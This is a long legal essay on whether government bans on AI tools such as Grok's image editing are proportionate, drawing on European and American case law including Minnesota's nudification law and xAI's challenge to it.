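Most of the users behind the fourteenfold rise in little more than a week seem to have joined in because the feature was free, took a few seconds to use and looked like a joke that everybody was making. A rise that fast can't be the work of committed abusers who would have found another tool. Casual users are also easy to deter. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply.

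Grok also published the image on the same network where the victim and her friends spent their time. A man who makes a similar picture with an open-weight model still has to post it himself, from his own account. Even if he posts it, the harm may spread less.

This evidence supports the suitability of blocking Grok, but it doesn't show that the blocks caused the fall. X had introduced the payment rule worldwide two days before Indonesia acted. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature further on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. A block on the whole service would cover that app too, so the blocks may have added something to X's own measures. The same figures could also help xAI, because they suggest that making one function harder to use removed much of the abuse without affecting the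 rest of Grok.

### Acting before there is proof

Regulators often have to decide before anyone has measured the scale of a problem. CCDH, for example, published its estimate on 22 January, 12 days after Indonesia's block. EU law deals with this kind of problem through the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has established its extent.

The precautionary principle grew out of cases about food and health. In March 1996 the EU banned exports of British beef because scientists had reported a probable link between a cattle disease, BSE, and a fatal brain disease in people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, holding that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but held that a regulator needs as thorough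 a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow and may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

A regulator with a few hundred verified images and complaints from victims would easily meet that standard, but one that has only read that chatbots might someday manipulate voters would not. It is also uncertain how far courts would extend the principle to restrictions on expression, each of which the state must normally justify with relevant and sufficient reasons. A ban can also do harm, just as waiting can. A blind user who loses the tool that reads her mail is worse off from the first day, whatever the regulator later learns about the risk.

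The principle mainly concerns uncertainty about the danger. With a ban on an AI tool, it is usually also uncertain whether the ban will work, and courts allow for that too. In *Jippes* (2001), a Dutch woman who kept sheep and goats challenged the EU's ban on vaccinating animals against foot-and-mouth disease. The Court of Justice held that it must judge such a measure on what the authorities knew when they adopted it, and strike it down only if their forecast was manifestly wrong. A ban may therefore have been lawful when it was adopted even if it later fails.

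A ban can become unlawful if the authority keeps it in place after learning that it has failed. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle treats precautionary measures as provisional and requires authorities to review them as new evidence arrives. The EU let British beef exports resume in 1999 under safety conditions, and in 2001 the Court of Justice ruled against France for refusing to accept the beef. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar approach to cannabis in 1994. It upheld the criminal ban even though experts disagreed about whether the ban worked, but it told legislators to keep checking the ban's effects, including against experience abroad.

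The European Court of Human Rights has applied the same logic to expression. *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) concerned British court orders that stopped two newspapers from reporting what a former intelligence officer said in his memoirs, *Spycatcher*. The Court accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States, but not for the period after, when anyone could bring a copy home. By then the information was no longer secret, and the orders could not make it secret again. A security ban on an AI model faces the same difficulty once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

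The authority has to start collecting evidence on the day it acts if its review is to be useful. For sexual images, it could compare victims' reports before and after the block and sample images from both the blocked tool and its rivals. For privacy, it would need to know how many people still reach the blocked service and how the services that others switched to use their data. Without figures from before the ban, it will struggle to show a court that anything has improved.

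## Would a milder measure do, and is the cost justified?

Even if a ban helps to achieve its aim, a court rejects it at the necessity stage if an available milder measure would work equally well.

Suppose a government blocks an image generator because teenagers use it to make sexual pictures of their classmates. It could instead have ordered the provider to:

- filter out requests to undress people in photographs
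- switch off the editing of uploaded photographs altogether
- check users' ages
- close the accounts of people who keep trying
- delete abusive pictures quickly after a complaint

The state could also have fined the provider or prosecuted the people who made the pictures. All these measures leave the tool available for harmless uses, such as making a picture of a lighthouse. The court should also consider them together, because a filter that misses many requests may work well enough if the provider also closes repeat offenders' accounts.

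A lot depends on how literally the court takes "equally well". A complete block will often prevent slightly more abuse than any measure that leaves the tool running, so if a milder measure had to match it exactly, few bans would fail at this stage. But if the court accepted a much less effective measure, it would lower the level of protection the government chose.

### Balancing and the essence of a right

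A city could prevent nearly all traffic deaths by banning cars. No speed limit would work as well, so the ban would pass the necessity stage, but few people would think it justified. Balancing deals with this kind of case by comparing the extra protection the ban provides with the extra harm it does to rights.

Courts never weigh the essence of a right in this way, because a government that has removed it loses the case outright. They rarely find that a state has gone that far. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. In 2017 it objected to parts of a planned agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada, but found the essence of privacy intact. As Trstenjak explains, the data revealed only certain aspects of a person's life,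 mainly to do with air travel.

A ban on one AI tool probably also leaves the essence of the right intact, so the dispute will usually be about necessity and balancing. That was the dispute in the two closest European rulings, which concerned a social network and a television channel.

### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a bill that would have changed who could vote in its provincial elections. Several people died on 14 and 15 May, and prisoners mutinied in the capital, Nouméa. On 14 May the French prime minister ordered a block on TikTok. It took effect the next day and lasted until 29 May.

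Two campaign groups, the Ligue des droits de l'homme and La Quadrature du Net, and three individuals challenged the block. An urgent applications judge refused to suspend it while it was still in force. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the applicants had not provided evidence that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them.

The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, held in its final ruling of 1 April 2025 that freedom of expression now includes the freedom to use online services and to speak on them. France's emergency law lets the interior minister block services that incite or glorify terrorism, but the prime minister had acted for other reasons. The court still found a sufficient legal basis in its long-standing case law, which lets the authorities exceed their normal powers in exceptional circumstances.

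It then set conditions for blocking a whole service on this basis. The block must be indispensable and provisional. There must be no technical means immediately available that would restrict rights less, and the block may last only as long as the authorities need to find such means and put them in place.

The prime minister had good reason to act, because people were using TikTok to spread calls for violence and its algorithms carried them to other users very quickly. The court accepted that he could block the service at first. But he had blocked all of it indefinitely, for as long as the disorder lasted, even if a milder measure became possible. The judges suggested that the authorities could have looked into blocking certain functions, if necessary with TikTok's help. They annulled the order as a disproportionate restriction.

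The order failed because it did not commit the government to looking for a milder measure. The court did not find that such a measure would have worked.

The victory came ten months after the block had ended, so it had little practical value for users. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. The warning seems justified about the legal basis, since a prime minister can now block a service for reasons that no statute mentions. But the conditions limit how long such a block can last, if a court enforces them in time.

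### The ban on RT France

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned the broadcasting of several Russian state media outlets on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One was RT France, a French-language news channel based in France. The ban covered cable, satellite, internet providers, video platforms and apps, and ran until 31 July.

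RT France asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the ban, arguing that a general and absolute ban destroyed the essence of free expression because it made an information service inaccessible throughout the EU. The court refused on 27 July 2022.

The judges disagreed because the ban was temporary and reversible. The Council could extend it only by adopting a new decision, and only while both the aggression and the propaganda continued. RT France's journalists could still do research and interviews in the EU, and the channel could sell its programmes for broadcast elsewhere.

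The judges also noted that Russia's state budget funded almost all of the channel's parent organisation, and that RT's global editor-in-chief had described the network as an "information arm" for use against the West in wartime. In RT France's programmes from the first four days of the war, guests called the invasion "defensive" and "a police operation", mostly without challenge from the presenters. The channel submitted clips to show that its coverage was balanced, but the court found many of them truncated or out of context.

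On necessity, the court considered whether the Council could instead have banned the channel only in some countries or only on some kinds of transmission, forbidden certain content, or required an on-screen warning. It held that none of these milder measures would be as effective. A ban on certain content would be "practically impossible" to apply to a rolling news channel, and a warning would have little effect.

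At the balancing stage, the court gave great weight to peace and the EU's security. It also noted that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. It concluded that this kind of reporting did not deserve the enhanced protection the press normally receives.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, call the judgment "arguably" a "deeply-problematic" application of European law. One weakness is its treatment of viewers. The court gave one paragraph to the public's right to receive information, reasoning that if the state may stop a broadcast, it may certainly stop people watching it. That does not follow, because a viewer who watches a hostile state's channel to learn what that state is telling people has done nothing to support the war.

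The court's emphasis on the ban being temporary also looks weaker now, because the ban was still in force more than four years later. The ban also affects ordinary people. In July 2026 the EU's highest court considered the case of three people in Germany who face prosecution for putting RT videos on a free website funded by donations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also* (2026) reports its conclusion that the ban covers anyone responsible for making the content available, no matter how little they share or how briefly.

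### Why one ban survived

The terms of the two orders mattered more to the outcomes than how long the bans actually lasted. The Council's ban would lapse on a fixed date without a new decision, whereas the French order set no end date. France lost even though it lifted the TikTok block after two weeks, while the Council won with a ban of five months.

RT France chose its own programmes, and the court found that they served a propaganda campaign, so a complete ban targeted the source of the harm. TikTok, by contrast, carried posts by thousands of people in New Caledonia, many of whom were presumably trying to find out which roads were safe. Its operator could also have switched off only some functions, which a television channel can't easily do.

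The courts also differed in how closely they reviewed the decisions. The General Court allowed the Council broad discretion because the ban was part of the EU's foreign policy, while the Conseil d'État fully reviewed the use of an emergency power that no statute defined.

Most AI tools are more like TikTok. People use them for many different purposes, most of them lawful, and the provider can usually disable one function or refuse one kind of request. A government could rely on the RT ruling only if a tool's output as a whole served the harmful purpose, as it would if a hostile state ran a chatbot to spread war propaganda. The government would have to prove both that the state controlled the chatbot and that its output was propaganda. Chinese censorship rules affect what DeepSeek's chatbot will write about politics, but they would not turn its answers on unrelated tasks, such as help with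 a spreadsheet, into propaganda.

### Upload filters and the limits of milder measures

The alternative to a ban is often a filter, but filters also restrict expression. The main European ruling on filters is *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), which concerned the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

Article 17 of the directive makes services such as YouTube liable when users upload copyrighted work without permission. A service can escape liability if, among other things, it makes its "best efforts" to keep out works that the owners have identified. Large services can do this only by checking uploads automatically before anyone sees them. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul these rules because they would block lawful uploads, including parodies and quotations.

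The court agreed that the filters restricted users' freedom of expression. It attributed the restriction to the EU's legislators, although private companies would run the filters, because the restriction followed directly from the liability rules. A government that orders an AI company to filter requests must therefore justify the filter, even if it chose filtering as a milder alternative to a ban.

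In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), Poland suggested a less restrictive system in which services would seek licences and take down infringing works after a complaint, without checking uploads in advance. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that this would restrict expression less but held that it would not protect copyright as effectively. It upheld Article 17 of the directive because of the safeguards around the filters. The court found that the directive rules out measures that block lawful uploads, guarantees users' right to quote and parody, and lets them complain and go to court. Copyright owners must also supply the relevant information about their works, and services do not have to block uploads they could find illegal only by assessing them independently.

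The Court of Justice of the European Union also warned that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression (*The obligation, on online content-sharing service providers, to review*, 2022). But it did not say how many mistakes would make a filter inadequate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticises the court for avoiding the central question of whether automated tools can ever meet this standard.

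An AI company may find the standard harder to meet than YouTube does. A copyright filter compares an upload with a work the owner has supplied, whereas an AI filter has to judge a new image, which does not show whether the woman in it consented. A company could avoid that judgement by refusing every sexual edit of a real person's photograph. This would block some lawful pictures, but far fewer than a ban would.

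### Canada's Oakes test

Canadian courts use a similar test from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil and about $600 in cash. Canadian law at the time required anyone caught with illegal drugs to prove that he did not intend to sell them.

In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a limit on a right must serve a pressing and substantial objective. The limit must be rationally connected to that objective and impair the right as little as possible, and its effects must be proportionate to its benefits. The rule in that case failed the rational connection test, known in European law as suitability, because possessing a small amount of a drug does not suggest that someone is dealing in it.

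Later Canadian cases address how effective the milder measure has to be. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren* (2009), a religious community objected to photographs on driving licences. The judges said an alternative need not achieve the government's aim to exactly the same degree, provided it does so in "a real and substantial manner". They still upheld the photograph rule, because licences without photographs would have made identity fraud easier. American courts also examine alternatives, which they call narrow tailoring.

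### An invented example

This invented example shows how much a case can depend on how well a safeguard works. An AI tool makes 10 million images a month, of which 50,000 (0.5%) are unlawful. A ban would end 70% of both lawful and unlawful use, and the remaining users would get around it. The provider instead offers a filter that would wrongly block 1% of lawful images. The provider says the filter would catch 95% of unlawful images, but the government thinks it would catch only 50%.

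| Measure | Unlawful images prevented | Lawful images prevented | Unlawful images remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 35,000 | 6,965,000 | 15,000 |
| Filter that catches 95% | 47,500 | 99,500 | 2,500 |
| Filter that catches 50% | 25,000 | 99,500 | 25,000 |

If the provider is right, the filter prevents more abuse than the ban and blocks about a seventieth as many lawful images, so the ban is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. However, about two thirds of the images the filter blocks are lawful, even with a 1% error rate, because lawful images outnumber unlawful ones by 199 to 1.

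If the government is right, the ban prevents 10,000 more unlawful images than the filter, so it passes the necessity stage unless another measure can make up the difference. Suppose the provider also closed repeat offenders' accounts, and this halved the number of unlawful images that got past the filter. The two measures together would prevent 37,500 unlawful images, and the ban would again be unnecessary.

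Without such a measure, the court moves on to balancing. The ban prevents 6,865,500 more lawful images than the weak filter does, or about 687 for each further unlawful image it prevents. Compared with doing nothing, the ban prevents only 199 lawful images for each unlawful one, and the government may prefer to cite that figure. But the filter alone would prevent 25,000 of the same unlawful images while preventing far fewer lawful ones.

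The filter has to catch 70% of unlawful images to match the ban. If it caught 69%, a strict court would treat the ban as more effective and go on to balancing, whereas a court following the Canadian approach could reject the ban as unnecessary.

The example also assumes that lawful and unlawful users give up at the same rate. If abusers were more likely to move to another tool, as the evidence on displacement suggests some would be, the ban would prevent fewer unlawful images for the same loss of lawful ones.

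### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of 687 to 1 counts every image equally, so it is a weaker argument against the ban than it looks. Hardly anyone would accept a ban at that ratio if the unlawful images were unlicensed pictures of cartoon characters, but many people would if they were sexual images of real children. Such an image may follow a child for years, which matters far more than losing a birthday card that someone can make with another tool in a minute.

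Some lawful images also matter more than others, so a political cartoonist who depends on the tool loses more than someone who wanted a funny picture of a cat. The losses also fall on different people. The child never chose to be involved, and most of the users who lose the tool have done nothing wrong.

Some judges doubt that courts can make such comparisons. In a 1988 American case, Justice Antonin Scalia said that weighing competing interests was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

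Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, replies that judges can at least grade the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious, which he scores as 1, 2 and 4. To allow for doubt, he multiplies each score by 1 if the evidence is reliable, a half if it is only plausible, and a quarter if it is merely not evidently false.

In the invented example, the extra sexual images of children would be a serious harm, with a value of 4. If it is only plausible that the ban would prevent them, the value falls to 2. The users' loss might be moderate and certain, which also gives 2. In a tie, Alexy would leave the choice to the legislature. Better evidence that the ban works, or evidence that users could easily switch to another tool, would break the tie in favour of the ban.

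The numbers still depend on judgement, and two judges could easily grade the same loss differently. The method is useful mainly because each judge has to say which grade she chose and why.

### The state's duties to protect

Defenders of bans can reasonably reply that the state also has a duty to protect the people whom the tool harms. The European Court of Human Rights has found several states in breach of this duty, including Finland in the case of the boy on the dating site. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in the bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. The Swedish courts acquitted him because secret filming was not in itself a crime. The European Court held that Sweden had failed to protect the girl's private life.

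The duty also covers data. In *I. v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that her colleagues had read her medical records, but the hospital's system could not show who had opened them. Finland was liable because it had not ensured that the records were secure.

German constitutional law requires this minimum under the *Untermaßverbot*, the prohibition of too little protection. A German legislature must therefore give people the protection they need without restricting freedom more than necessary.

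Providers may also overstate their safeguards to avoid a ban, and they often choose how their filters are tested. A filter that catches 95% of last month's abusive requests may catch far fewer once users have shared new wordings. In January 2026 the separate Grok app reportedly still generated images undressing people after X had restricted the feature. In the invented example, a fall from 95% to 50% changes the result at the necessity stage. If the government relies on a provider's claims and the filter fails, the harm falls on the victims.

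This is a strong argument for refusing to treat a safeguard as equally effective until someone independent has tested it. It is a much weaker argument for a long or permanent ban, because the doubt about the filter lasts only until it is tested. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court also limited the duty to protect, saying it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Sweden could have fulfilled its duty by making secret filming a crime, without banning cameras.

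### Who must prove what

The state has to justify the ban. In the RT case, the General Court of the European Union explained that, under EU sanctions law, a decision that targets a particular company needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", with specific and concrete evidence. A government that bans an AI tool should be able to show how much harm the tool causes, how much of that harm the ban is likely to prevent, and why the obvious milder measures would prevent less.

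A state defending a ban does not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would achieve the same result. The Court of Justice held this in *Commission v Italy* (2009), when it upheld Italy's ban on motorcycles towing trailers, a combination Italy considered dangerous.

But the government must disclose what it knows. In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), tobacco companies challenged a nearly total ban on tobacco advertising. The government had studied alternatives but refused to give the court the documents. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban, partly because the government had not shown that a partial ban would work less well. Beverley McLachlin, then one of the judges, said it was hard not to infer that the withheld studies undercut the government's case. The Indian judges in the cryptocurrency case were more lenient, since they barely examined the central bank's reasons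 for rejecting alternatives.

The provider also has to produce evidence, because it knows most about its own safeguards. It should give the authority its test results, including the failures, and let outsiders repeat the tests. If it refuses, it has little reason to complain when the authority assumes the worst. A provider that says a ban will ruin it should also submit its accounts. RT France told the court that it faced liquidation, but the judges found no evidence of an imminent risk.

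Users who bring a case should explain what they used the tool for and why another tool would not replace it. The applicants in the TikTok case failed to get an urgent suspension because they could not show concrete harm of this kind.

Sometimes nobody can prove how well a filter works, because the tool is new and has not been properly tested. The state has to justify the restriction, so it should normally lose if the doubt remains. A court will probably be more lenient for a short time if the images show real children, but it should expect the government to have the filter tested while the ban is in force.

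## How American courts test a ban

How much the government has to prove in an American court depends on the kind of law it has passed. If a state closed a chatbot company's office because the building was a fire hazard, the First Amendment would hardly matter. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. A ban on the chatbot itself is different, since people use it to write and to find information. American lawyers still dispute whether such a ban restricts speech. If a court accepts that it does, the court then asks whether the law depends on the content of that speech.

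A law is content-based if officials have to look at what someone is saying to know whether it applies. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed larger signs for political messages than for directions to a church service. The Supreme Court struck down the rule as content-based, although the town was not trying to silence the church. A ban on chatbots that discuss suicide would also be content-based, while a ban on chatbots that store data abroad would be content-neutral because it would apply whatever people talked about.

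Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored, which here means that no less restrictive measure would work as well. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that in effect confined many sexual cable channels to night-time hours. Congress had imposed it because the channels' scrambled pictures sometimes leaked into the homes of non-subscribers. The Court reasoned that cable companies could instead block the channels for any household that asked.

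Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The government needs only a substantial interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York require bands in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The city did not have to prove that this was the least restrictive way to keep the noise down.

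A few kinds of speech have no First Amendment protection, including child pornography and obscenity (sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value). A state can ban these, but its law may also cover protected speech.

### Overbreadth and prior restraint

A company can ask a court to stop the state from applying a law to it, or bring a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down the whole law. One ground for a facial challenge is overbreadth, meaning that the law covers a substantial amount of lawful speech along with what the state may forbid. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down as overbroad a federal law that made it a crime to sell pictures of illegal animal cruelty. Because hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., the law's wording also covered hunting magazines sold there.

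In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that judges must consider the full range of a law's applications and compare the unconstitutional ones with the rest, so a few odd examples are not enough to strike down a whole law.

A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it unconstitutional. The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), concerned a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A state court had closed the paper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed that order because the officials could sue for libel over anything false.

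A company could compare an order closing its chatbot to the order against that newspaper, since both stop future speech because of past speech. The state would reply that it was withdrawing a defective product. The company's argument is weaker against a law that only imposes penalties afterwards, even if fear of those penalties leads a provider to block a lot of material in advance.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

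In 2026, Minnesota passed the first American law against nudification tools, and xAI's challenge to it is probably the closest American courts have come to testing an AI ban. The law targets only these tools, so it should be easier to defend than an outright ban on generative AI.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (HF 1606) forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or video, or doing it for them. Nudifying means showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

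HF 1606 has no exception for people who consent to the picture, and it does not require the provider to know what the user was doing. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 1,000 covered pictures could cost a provider $500 million. Under the text, the penalty applies to uses of the tool, not views of the picture, although Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes it as applying every time someone accesses a deepfake. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

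Three women told legislators that a man they had trusted for years had made pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work. Legislators approved the bill 197 to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

### What the courts have decided

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked Judge Donovan Frank, of the federal trial court in Minnesota, for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on 31 July. He wrote that a company that had waited nearly three months did not seem to face immediate harm.

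xAI also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement until the case ended. A court considering one asks whether the challenger is likely to win and whether it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. It also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

The US Justice Department filed a statement the day before the hearing. It argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no side on the injunction, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), although the article's headline suggests that it supported xAI.

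Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. According to extracts in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), he thought xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, because nobody disputed the harm nudification causes. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that a few days later he refused to block the law during xAI's appeal.

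The judge did not decide whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues complex and said he would address them when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss. This ruling is therefore not a precedent for the view that a state may ban nudification tools.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban* (Carmenaty, 2026). Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so the judges may think xAI has a good case, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order does not settle the First Amendment question.

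The injunction lasts while the appeal continues. xAI had asked Frank only to stop enforcement against itself, though news reports describe the whole law as on hold. An order against the attorney general would not normally prevent the people in the pictures from suing.

Both sides can point to losses while a case is pending. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines. Minnesota argues that every day without the law brings more abusive images. The decision to grant or refuse an injunction can matter more to users and victims than the final judgment, which may come years later.

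### Lawful images the law may catch

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people without their consent. It says its own rules forbid making them, and it has begun suing users who get around its safeguards. Its case, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* summarises it, is that HF 1606 is content-based and overbroad.

The definition of "intimate part" covers the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals. xAI says the law could therefore reach pictures of:

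- a politician as a shirtless strongman
- two overweight governors as sumo wrestlers
- a man in swimming trunks
- an adult who asked for a nude picture of herself

It also objects that the law has no exceptions for journalism, medicine, education or art. The law could apply to a surgeon who used an AI tool to show a patient how she might look after breast reconstruction, even if she had asked for the picture.

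The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that satire is fully exempt because nobody would mistake it for fact. But the test in HF 1606 is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the governor. Someone could know that the sumo match never happened and still believe that the thighs are his.

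The state concedes more than it needs to about swimwear. It says the law would not cover a real photograph of a competitive swimmer in Speedos but would cover an image in which an AI tool had replaced a fully clothed man's outfit with Speedos. Such an image may well humiliate him, but it is far from pornographic. The state suggests that the Minnesota Supreme Court could settle the meaning of "intimate part", and a narrow reading would put many of xAI's examples outside the law.

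The state also argues that people can make any of these pictures in other ways. A satirist can use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This argument may help the state under intermediate scrutiny, where courts consider whether speakers have other ways to express themselves. It is less convincing under strict scrutiny, and it hardly applies to a satirist who can't use Photoshop.

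### The state's defence

Minnesota argues that HF 1606 regulates conduct, because the law controls what a tool can do rather than what anyone says. The state relies on a 2024 appeals court decision that compared selling software for breaking copyright locks to selling lock picks to people who want to break into a bookshop. On this view, intermediate scrutiny applies at most.

The comparison to a lock pick doesn't quite fit. A lock pick works the same way whatever is in the books, but nobody can tell whether a tool has violated HF 1606 without looking at the picture it made. After *Reed*, that looks like a content-based rule. A court could still uphold it under strict scrutiny, where the state has better arguments.

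Many of the images that HF 1606 covers have little or no constitutional protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects some computer-generated images that involve no real child, but HF 1606 applies only to images of identifiable people. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put a real girl's face on a picture of an adult having sex. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the interest in protecting the child strong enough to justify the conviction.

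The state also argues, less convincingly, that the Constitution doesn't protect sexual images of adults spread without consent. It cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against "revenge porn". But the court applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the images as unprotected, and it upheld the law partly because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had spread the image intentionally and had known or should have known that the person did not consent. HF 1606 has neither requirement.

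xAI argues that the ban is not narrowly tailored because milder laws already exist, such as Minnesota's law against spreading sexual deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images after a complaint. Minnesota replies that these laws help only after someone has found the picture, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. It also argues that the harm begins when the tool makes the picture, before anyone shares it. This is a serious answer because a takedown rule can't stop a picture from being made.

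Minnesota also quotes *Playboy*, where the Supreme Court said that targeted blocking is less restrictive than banning. But in that case each household could choose whether to block the channels, whereas HF 1606 removes a function for everybody. xAI admits it can switch off the relevant editing feature and leave the rest of Grok's image tool running. This gives the state a better argument, though one it could not make if it had banned Grok altogether.

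Both sides also use xAI's figures. The company says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Minnesota treats these numbers as proof that existing laws and safeguards have failed, but they could equally be evidence that xAI is good at catching offenders. A judge can't tell which reading is right without knowing how many abusive images got through.

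The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for xAI, which has to prove overbreadth. It has given examples of lawful images but hasn't estimated how many there are compared with unlawful ones, and most of the harmless uses it describes, such as colouring pages and restored family photographs, don't fall under HF 1606. If the Eighth Circuit applies *Moody* rigorously, the law could survive because of this gap. An exception for consent would make the law much easier to defend.

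### Election deepfakes

Laws against deceptive political deepfakes have raised similar problems. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws against election deepfakes.

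California's AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who knowingly or recklessly spread deceptive AI content about elections. Parody was legal only with a label in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the plaintiff said the label would have filled his entire video. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought candidates could usually answer false videos with their own speech, and that narrower laws, such as those against defamation, could deal with the rest.

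In August 2025 Mendez permanently struck down AB 2839. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He based the AB 2655 ruling on Section 230 rather than the First Amendment. Section 230 is a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The ruling may help platforms more than AI companies, because a chatbot's maker helps to create the content.

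Minnesota's election deepfake law, passed in 2023, goes further than California's by making it a crime to spread some deepfakes before an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it. The trial judge held that Kohls had no standing (the right to bring the case) because the law did not cover his obvious parodies. Franson had standing, but the judge refused an injunction because she had waited too long.

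The Eighth Circuit agreed on 9 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), Franson's 16-month delay undercut the urgency she claimed. Frank relied on the trial judge's ruling in that case when he denied xAI's emergency request. The appeals court may have found a three-month delay much easier to excuse.

Musk's company X sued over the same law in April 2025, arguing that it would lead to the censorship of "wide swaths of valuable political speech" (Reuters, *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns*, 2025). A platform can be prosecuted for leaving up a borderline video but faces no penalty for removing a lawful one, so it has an incentive to remove both. AI providers have the same incentive under HF 1606.

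A court struck down California's law on the merits, while Minnesota's survived an early challenge because of timing. The Minnesota ruling is therefore not a victory for election deepfake laws.

### TikTok v. Garland

The main counterexample is *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld, on 17 January 2025, a law that could close an entire platform with 170 million American users. The law gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until 19 January to sell the American service. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user.

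In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress was worried that China could obtain Americans' data, regardless of what they posted. TikTok collected data such as users' locations, contacts and private messages, and Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. The justices accepted that China might use the data to track federal employees or blackmail people.

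Under intermediate scrutiny, Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive measure. TikTok had offered to store data in the United States under outside supervision, but the government doubted that anyone could police the arrangement, and the court deferred to that judgement. The law also allowed TikTok to stay open under a new owner with all of its videos still online.

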